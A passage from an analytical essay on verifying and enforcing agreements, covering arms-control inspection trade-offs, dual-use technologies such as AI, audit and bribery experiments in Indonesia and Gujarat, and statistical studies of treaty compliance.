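Enforcement can also expose members' secrets. If each member lost trade secrets worth another 2 by hosting inspectors, the agreement in the example would need ten members instead of eight. Exposing military secrets creates a further problem, because a rival may use them to attack.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see the secrets that inspections give away as the main obstacle to arms limits. They regard the inspection budget as usually negligible next to the cost of arms or war. In their model, a deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal (the security requirement).

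The following invented numbers illustrate the model's requirements. Two rivals are dividing something worth 200. If they fought now, the inspecting state could expect 100 and the inspected state 80, and the fighting would destroy the other 20. With a new weapon, the inspected state could expect 180 from a fight. The inspecting state needs a month to notice secret work and react, and a month of work costs 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing the weapon.

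A month of cheating is therefore worth 0.1 × (180 − 80) − 2 = 8 to the inspected state. A deal can offer it at most 20 for complying, the amount that fighting would destroy. The state loses that reward if the weapon appears (probability 0.1) or if the work fails and inspectors detect it (probability 0.9 times the monthly detection probability). The deal deters cheating only if the expected loss is at least 8, so inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the work each month.

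The inspected state could also expel the inspectors and start work openly. It could then expect 0.1 × 180 + 0.9 × 80 − 2 = 88, so the deal must give it at least 88, leaving at most 112 for the inspecting state. Before any inspections, the inspecting state could expect 100 from a fight. If what its inspectors learn raises that figure by more than 12, it does better by attacking, and no division of the 200 will satisfy both sides.

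If the weapon is easier to build, with a two-in-ten chance of success each month, inspectors need a much higher chance of detecting the work, 87.5%, and inspections can give away at most 2 units of military advantage instead of 12.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Their proof assumes that a cheater can make only a little progress before the other side reacts. In the example, if a month's work had a one-in-four chance of success, cheating would be worth 23 and the largest possible reward would still be 20, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. When a technology allows a fast breakout, the lack of time to respond can therefore prevent a deal even if no secrets are at stake.

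### Three tests of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went into Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended the programmes but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct the inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt.

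Coe and Vaynman offer another explanation, based largely on Gregory Koblentz's research. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

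This is good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had stopped its programmes. In the earlier years it also had weapons work to hide. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up and avoided the 2003 war, but this is harder to support. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout this period, and it might have kept trying after Iraq proved it was disarmed. If Saddam expected that, he had little reason to accept a deal even if inspectors leaked nothing.

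The interwar years allow a better comparison, because the same governments succeeded with one kind of weapon and failed with others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Any country with conscription had a reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

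France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces, and Britain refused. British documents show that it refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and the Admiralty wanted to hide this. This supports the claim that secrets blocked the deal. But much of the British worry was about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany in the Locarno treaty of 1925. Ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how weak Britain was. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that a rival will exploit the information, which is somewhat different from losing an ally's confidence.

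For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare two failed negotiations with two later successes. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers and relied on satellites instead. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the negotiators chose to limit silos and submarines because satellites could count those, though not the missiles themselves. They also mention there that the 1964 proposal may instead have failed because a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

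The other pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to stealth technology and radar in the United States, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The INF Treaty of 1987 solved much of the problem with a scanner at the gate of a single Soviet missile factory. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so the scanner measured the second stage, without anyone opening the container.

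These records show that negotiators on both sides weighed detection against secrecy, often explicitly. They don't establish whether the trade-off became milder before or after leaders began to want a deal. By 1986 the Soviet leadership had decided that inspections would mainly reveal the army's disorganisation, and that its generals had exaggerated the danger. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before, wanted an agreement, which gave him a reason to find the risks acceptable.

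The three arms races are important cases because together they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than at random, so they do not show how often the trade-off prevents a deal.

### Technologies that look civilian

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied a wider range of cases, covering 24 weapons technologies over 29 periods. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection reveals more about other military and industrial activity when the technology is widely used.

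| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

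Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors inside the plant can tell what it is doing. States accepted inspectors because they could learn little from a nuclear plant about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

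Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it has many uses and its military uses are hard to recognise. Satellites moved into this zone during the Cold War. In the 1960s they did a few distinct jobs, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without agreeing on any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and both superpowers' armed forces depended on satellites for many other tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

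The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and its lack of inspectors fits the pattern. States can ban a technology of this kind, but they struggle to verify compliance.

Jane Vaynman's two papers, written with different co-authors, partly disagree about SALT I. In the earlier paper, Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. An American intelligence estimate from 1962 shows that the United States could already see the main Soviet launch sites but could not tell space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and pads. By 1971 the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos. The silos and the better satellites probably both helped, because silos are easy to recognise but still have to be photographed.

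Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems look the same from outside, and a government that let inspectors examine an algorithm might reveal the workings of many of its other systems. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI, since its effects are easier to observe, but they accept that a response would then come only after the damage.

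The forecast may be right for software, but it is less well supported for agreements that would limit computing hardware, because Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They expected most of the technologies they left out to fall in the dead zone too, but they did not study whether inspectors could count chips without examining what runs on them. The INF factory scanner shows that a well-chosen measurement can make a trade-off milder. Vaynman and Volpe's classification also has only five dead-zone cases, and they judged each technology knowing how the negotiations had ended.

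### Other reasons why limits are rare

Some scholars doubt that most negotiations fail over inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments first have to want a deal, and that the great powers currently see little harm in having none. The superpowers began serious talks only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened them, and nothing comparable has happened since relations worsened in recent years. Each side also fears that if it looks eager, the other will demand concessions elsewhere. For example, a Russian official might want to hold back arms control as a bargaining chip over Ukraine.

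The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, supports this view. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such limits for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed that week in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The two countries reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

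When the United States and Russia failed to replace New START, the reported dispute was over who should be in the treaty and on what terms. The lack of a workable inspection method does not explain the failure, because both governments had once accepted New START's inspection rules. Secrecy may still have played some part, since inspections that seem safe in calm times become more dangerous when war seems more likely.

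The risk of revealing secrets to inspectors may matter more for China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But China has resisted President Trump's push for a three-way treaty, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) discusses its smaller arsenal as one reason. A state with fewer weapons has more to lose if inspectors learn where they are. It may also refuse because a treaty would lock in its disadvantage. Both explanations predict that China would refuse, so its refusal is weak evidence for either.

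Another explanation is that states resist limits on weapons in which they lead. Coe and Vaynman cite research by James Cameron on American beliefs in nuclear superiority, and by John Maurer on how the United States favoured limits where the Soviet Union was ahead. They reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to have it cheaply, through a deal that preserves its lead. In their model, the leading state can secure such a deal by compensating the other. In practice, the weaker state may doubt that the compensation will continue once it stops trying to catch up.

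Other researchers, including Nancy Gallagher, see domestic politics as the main obstacle to agreements. American treaties need the Senate's consent, and hawks can always argue that the inspections are too weak. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks have this argument only because secrecy rules out stronger inspections. That may be true of sincere hawks, but a politician who opposes any agreement with a rival can ask for inspections that no state would accept.

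In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval, such as a change of leader, makes a rival harder to predict. States that used to trust each other start to hedge by replacing informal understandings with written rules and modest exchanges of information, while states that expected each other to cheat become willing to risk an agreement if the monitoring is intrusive.

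Suppose a state values a rival's restraint at 10, and loses 3 in money and secrets by monitoring well enough to catch cheating before it does harm. If the state is 90% sure that the rival will cheat, a deal is worth (0.1 × 10) − 3 = −2. If a new leader takes over the rival and the state lowers its estimate to 50%, the deal is worth (0.5 × 10) − 3 = 2. The state still has no particular reason to trust the new leader, but it is now unsure enough that the rival will cheat to make a deal worth trying.

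Uncertainty about a rival helps to explain the timing of agreements. The trade-off alone does not, because the secrets at a missile factory change little from year to year. Vaynman opens the book with the INF negotiations, when each government was unsure what to make of the other. But Gorbachev brought both uncertainty and a real wish for agreement, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two in this case. A better test would be an upheaval that made a rival less predictable but no friendlier.

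## Experiments on audits, fines and bribery

The models so far assume that a potential violator cheats when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Researchers can test this in experiments by setting the gain, the penalty and the chance of an audit, then observing what people do. Because nobody can run such experiments on governments, the evidence comes from students, villages, auditors and factories.

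### Paying for an enforcer in the laboratory

In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, the members of an agreement pay an enforcer to make sure that they all comply. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (2008), McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues tested the idea on 160 students, who played in groups of ten for 13 rounds. In each round, the students chose whether to join an agreement to make one unit of an unnamed product. A unit cost its maker 7 experimental dollars and gave everyone in the group 3, including the maker. If too few students joined, nobody produced and everyone earned 8. Ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar.

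The researchers ran four versions of the game with 40 students each. In the simplest one, anyone who joined produced automatically, and an agreement needed three members. With paid enforcement, members could join and then fail to produce. An enforcer had an 80% chance of auditing each member and fined cheats 6. Groups could not choose whether to buy enforcement, because the experimenters built a fee of 8.08 into each member's earnings whenever an agreement formed. With this fee, an agreement needed six members to be worthwhile.

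In a high-cost version, members paid the same total, 15.08, but could not cheat, so the researchers could separate the effect of the cost from that of cheating. The last version had paid enforcement but required all ten students to join.

| Version | Members needed | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average membership | Members who complied | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
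| Cheating impossible, low cost | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | All | 4.1 |
| Paid enforcement | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Cheating impossible, high cost | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | All | 3.8 |
| Paid enforcement, everyone must join | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.3 |

The model predicted that paid enforcement would raise production from three units to six, but production fell from 4.1 units to 2.5. Most of the drop came from cheating. The higher cost alone had little effect on production, because agreements formed less often but had more members.

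That much cheating is surprising, because a cheat saved 4 but faced an expected fine of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. For a violator that keeps its gain, the inspection models imply that an audit probability of 67% should have been enough. But cheating lost only eight US cents on average. Compared with an honest member, a cheat ended up 2 worse off four times in five and 4 better off one time in five. The experimenters told the students the audit probability and the fine, but not the expected fine. McEvoy and colleagues call the cheating a puzzle and suggest that stricter enforcement would reduce it. Enforcement set exactly at a model's threshold is probably too weak.

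The cheating also removed the benefit of joining. When an agreement with paid enforcement formed, honest members earned 7.67 on average and cheats could expect to earn 7.86, about the same as the 8 they would have earned with no agreement. Students who stayed out earned 21.06.

Requiring all ten students to join solved much of this problem, because nobody could stay outside an agreement and still benefit from it. Agreements formed far more often, and honest members earned 15.46. But the share of members who cheated hardly changed. If members cheated independently at that rate, only about one ten-member agreement in thirty would have no cheats, so a ban that a single cheat can defeat would usually fail.

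I would not use that rate as a forecast for treaties. The students could not talk to each other, the experimenters kept audits and fines private, and the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so cheating could not hurt anyone's reputation. Governments deal with the same few rivals for decades, and they can refuse to pay a fine.

In later experiments, players did some of the policing themselves. In McEvoy (2012), members of an agreement and outsiders could pay to punish one another. Outsiders, who were free-riding themselves, were as likely as members to punish a member who broke a commitment, whether or not the members could credibly enforce the agreement on their own. This is mildly encouraging for treaties, which often need help from states with no direct stake in a violation. But punishing someone in a laboratory costs very little, and the target cannot retaliate with military force.

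Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, ran a related game with Chilean fishers who share exclusive rights to a fishing area. Coalition members paid to watch for poachers, and the government imposed the penalties. The fishers often formed coalitions even when their monitoring could not deter the poachers, as the theory predicted. This suggests that people will sometimes pay for imperfect monitoring, at least when a higher authority imposes the penalties.

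### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian village road projects. Engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken measured missing expenditure as the difference between the village's official accounts and the engineers' estimates.

Some villages knew in advance that their chance of a central government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Missing expenditure fell by about eight percentage points. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this reduction was worth more than the audits cost.

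The result supports the prediction in the models that an announced inspection rate can deter cheating. It is less useful for deciding how many inspections a regime needs, because Olken compared only a very low audit rate with a guaranteed audit. An inspectorate that could afford to visit only one site in five would have to guess how much of the deterrent effect it would get.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. According to the research centre J-PAL, organisers invited ordinary residents to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers know what they were paid but can't easily tell how much stone is under a road. Treaties that rely on members to report each other have a similar weakness, since members can only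 report what they can see.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm they chose and paid themselves. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random.

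At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the auditors furthest from the engineers' readings to 52,500 for the closest half.

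The remaining plants kept the old system, which had strict formal rules. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

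Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit kept the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

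Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest people taking the job. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of the plants under the new rules just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

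The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

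The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's own records suggest that these plants responded to more honest reports because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one in ten cases when a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than seven in ten when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

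### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after engineers unexpectedly re-checked their work there. Both findings suggest that auditors responded to the risk that someone would check their figures, though neither comes from a randomised comparison.

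The trial is a weaker test of whether high pay prevents bribery. The reform raised the average fee by 21,000 rupees, but taking real measurements cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more than making them up. Most of the extra money therefore went toward the cost of doing the job, and an honest auditor under the new rules was no richer, on average, than a dishonest one under the old rules.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. This fits the bribery condition in the inspection models, where a good salary deters an official from taking bribes only if the official might lose it.

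The reform's benefits appear to have exceeded its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate a gross cost of around $1,300 per plant and a benefit from lower pollution of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat adopted the reform as law in January 2015, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. India's environment ministry issued national audit rules on 29 August 2025, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things. The rules assign auditors at random and allow them to be suspended or debarred for misconduct, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. Critics at Law and Other Things argue that unclear lines of authority and limited transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

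The adoption shows that governments find random assignment practical, but it is no evidence that the effect lasts or that random assignment works alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that it is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

Automatic monitoring can involve the same conflict of interest as human auditing. When plants in Surat, Gujarat, installed continuous emissions monitors, they chose and paid the vendors. The regulator found that the devices were recording incorrect measurements and ordered independent calibration, according to Rongmon Deka, a researcher at the University of Chicago.

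### Why extra visits achieved less

In the same period, the researchers and the regulator also tried sending government inspectors to plants more often. Recently retired staff made the extra visits, roughly doubling the total from two to four per plant per year, according to a preliminary account by 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the plants only slightly improved their compliance.

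The main explanation is that the experiment assigned the extra visits at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

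The pattern of penalties helps to explain this difference. A random visit would often reveal a moderate violation, which the regulator rarely punished severely, and the regulator was already visiting many of the plants where it might find more serious violations. By contrast, the audit reform made reports more accurate at every plant that filed them, including heavily polluting plants that had been buying clean results.

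A trial of the continuous monitors also produced weak results. All the plants installed the devices, but only some sent their data to the regulator. The evaluators, writing for 3ie (2020), suggested two possible reasons for the weak results. The regulator could not punish plants on the basis of the data, and merely having a monitor might have changed how the comparison plants behaved.

Assigning auditors at random worked well because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient one. Selecting plants at random worked badly because the regulator made no use of what it already knew about them. A uniform inspection rate has the same drawback in the inspection models.

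Targeting inspections works less well against a violator who plans ahead. A government can keep its declared sites in compliance to attract fewer inspections, whereas a textile plant can't easily disguise what business it is in. The Gujarat regulator's information was poor even about ordinary factories, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An international inspectorate would do better to aim most visits at the most likely violators while keeping some chance of a random visit everywhere.

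### From factories to governments

These trials apply most directly to enforcement within a country. If the pesticide firm in the earlier example is cheating without its government's knowledge, the government can assign the auditor, pay the auditor from a common fund and recheck some of the results. A technology limit that let firms hire their own auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

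International inspectorates avoid the worst part of that arrangement. The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors and get most of their money from assessed contributions, so a state can't hire a more lenient agency. A treaty would give up some of this independence if it let states reject inspectors until they got one they liked. A member that pays a large share of the budget also has some of the influence that the plants had over their auditors.

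Random re-checks could also work internationally, with some changes. In Gujarat, the engineers typically arrived about ten days after the auditor. A factory that discharges waste every day will probably still be doing so then, but a government that is cheating could use the time to move equipment or clean a building. An inspectorate could instead have a second laboratory test duplicate samples from the original visit, which would check the analysis but not whether the inspectors had looked in the right places.

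The penalties are much harder to reproduce internationally. In the year before the audit trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the sampled plants. No inspectorate has that power over a state. An honest report about a state with a Security Council veto might have no more effect than the data from those emissions monitors.

Gujarat's plants were also subject to the High Court, which created the audit system in 1996 and later refused an industry request to abolish the audit requirement. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed, some said the rules did not apply to them, and others risked a penalty. Besides failing to report, a state can leave the treaty.

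The stakes in the experiments were small as well. Each plant had less than about $2 million in reported capital investment, and a student who got away with cheating gained 40 US cents. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept losses that would ruin a factory owner. It could also offer an inspector a far larger bribe than any textile plant could afford.

Finally, every field trial took place at sites inspectors already knew about. The engineers in Indonesia knew where the road was, and the auditors in Gujarat knew which chimney to test. Better incentives for inspectors do not help them find a secret plant.

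The effects may also fade. The audit trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who re-check the auditors' work might eventually start colluding with them. An international inspectorate has to last for decades, and for a specialised technology, the people qualified to re-check an inspector's work may well be that inspector's former colleagues.

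## Statistical studies of treaties and state capacity

Researchers can't randomly assign treaties to governments, as they assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat. To learn why states comply, they have to compare the treaties and laws that governments chose to adopt. Most scholars agree that states usually keep their agreements, but they disagree about why. They therefore also disagree about how much of the budget for a technology limit should go to helping members comply and how much to catching those that cheat.

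### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. They attributed most violations to ambiguous rules, limited state capacity, and the time a society needs to make the changes a treaty requires. If they are right, treaty members should clarify the rules, negotiate disputes, pay for technical help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were costly and had little legitimacy, because only major powers can impose them alone. Retaliation over a minor breach can also set off a long series of reprisals.

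In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed with what they called the managerial school that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but argued that this may only mean the treaties were easy to keep, since governments avoid promises they expect to break. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts the wrong notes at the concerts, and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

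Deeper treaties, which require larger changes in policy, are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. To sustain a 5% cut, the threatened punishment has to last two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and in their example even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

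They then looked for deep agreements without enforcement and found few. SALT I froze missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Even the original Montreal Protocol mostly confirmed cuts that CFC producers were already making. Later amendments went much further.

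The nuclear treaties at the end of the Cold War fit their argument less well. START I cut warheads by about 40% without any formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made large cuts anyway. That is plausible, but the depth of a treaty is then hard to test, because it depends on what a state would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe that, so a critic can always argue that a treaty that worked without penalties was shallow.

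The managerial school also points out that treaty bodies hardly ever punish anyone. In a 1998 follow-up, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs answers that punishment would also be rare if the threat of it deterred violations. Rare punishment is therefore consistent with both views.

### The correlation between depth and enforcement

The follow-up article also reports a statistical test. Downs and two colleagues took the 50 multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five contained no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five were worded too vaguely to classify, with phrases such as "appropriate action". The other ten referred to specific sanctions, procedures for imposing sanctions, fines, or enforcement in domestic law.

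The researchers scored each agreement's enforcement from its text. They scored its depth by comparing states' behaviour when they signed it with the most recent published accounts of its effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is 0.55, so either score accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other. If the 50 agreements were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.58 to 0.84.

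Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But only ten agreements had clear enforcement provisions, so scoring a few of them differently could change the figure considerably. The margin of error does not account for scoring mistakes.

The correlation also doesn't show what caused what. Downs's interpretation is that governments insist on penalties before they accept a costly obligation. The penalties may instead have produced the changes in behaviour that the researchers then scored as depth. Or strong public concern about a problem may have led governments both to cut pollution and to write tougher treaties. Because change is measured from the date of signing, a cheap substitute invented later would also make an agreement look deep even if it had achieved nothing.

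Most importantly for the dispute with Chayes and Chayes, neither score measures compliance. To show that deep agreements need enforcement, a study would have to include many that lack it and check whether states broke those more often. Downs acknowledges that this comparison is hardly possible because governments usually attach enforcement provisions to deep agreements. He offers a few exceptions, such as ambitious fishing agreements with weak enforcement, which states often violated. These cases support his view, but he did not select them systematically.

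A change in the rules for oil tankers provides better evidence, because the industry and the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged at least three times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could check in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. According to research by Ronald Mitchell that Downs and colleagues cite, compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect.

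The managerial school can cite the tanker case as evidence that visibility matters, since a missing tank is much easier to see than oil released at night, and Downs and colleagues can cite it as evidence that the threat of detention matters. In the inspection models, deterrence depends on both. Tanker owners had been able to comply before, since they installed expensive equipment once they had a strong enough reason.

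Enforcement could still be harmful if it drove members away. To test this, Downs compared 14 of the 50 agreements that began with broad membership and soft obligations to seven that began with few members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others later. Nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The agreements that began small produced deeper cooperation, even after allowing for their size, and their membership grew by an average of 308%.

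Seven agreements are too few to establish a general rule, and their founders may have started small because they expected others to follow. Starting small also works only if the founders can wait for other countries to join. Countries outside a pollution treaty can do some damage in the meantime, but a country outside a ban on a decisive weapon may finish building one.

### Separating a treaty's effect from the choice to sign it

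Even a large difference in behaviour between members and non-members may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which countries chose to join rather than from the treaty. Suppose half of 100 countries favour open markets for foreign currency and keep them open 90% of the time, while the other half do so 30% of the time. Forty-five countries from the first group and five from the second join a treaty that requires open markets. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, its members will still have open markets 84% of the time and non-members only 36%.

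A well-known exchange about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) concerned this problem. Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade, but they can join the Fund first and accept the article later. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that the legal commitment made violations more damaging to a government's reputation.

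Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they accepted the article, so those that accepted it had already shown that they were able and willing to comply. The commitment itself seemed to have little effect once her statistical model allowed for unmeasured factors, such as political will, that might affect both the decision to accept and later behaviour.

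Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and make them comply more. They still found an effect when they matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not. Matching can only remove differences that researchers have measured, and political will is hard to measure. Von Stein's method is meant to account for unmeasured differences, but its results depend on assumptions about their statistical form. The exchange showed that a simple comparison can greatly overstate a treaty's effect, but it did not settle how large the effect of Article VIII was.

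Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their restraint alone doesn't show that the treaty works. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated states' underlying preferences from their records of joining treaties, then compared members with non-members that had been about as likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

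This is among the best statistical evidence that a technology limit can restrain states, as well as attract states that would have held back anyway. But few states have pursued nuclear weapons, so the estimate depends on a small number of decisions. It also combines the effects of everything that comes with membership, including IAEA safeguards and easier access to civilian nuclear technology, so it cannot isolate the effect of the legal promise. Members also have more reason than non-members to hide weapons work, and any undiscovered programme counts as compliance in the data.

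### Powerful states and inefficient ones

Studying the European Union avoids part of the selection problem, because EU laws generally bind every member once adopted, including governments that voted against them. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Tanja Börzel, Tobias Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) compares how often member states broke EU law, using the European Commission's legal proceedings against them.

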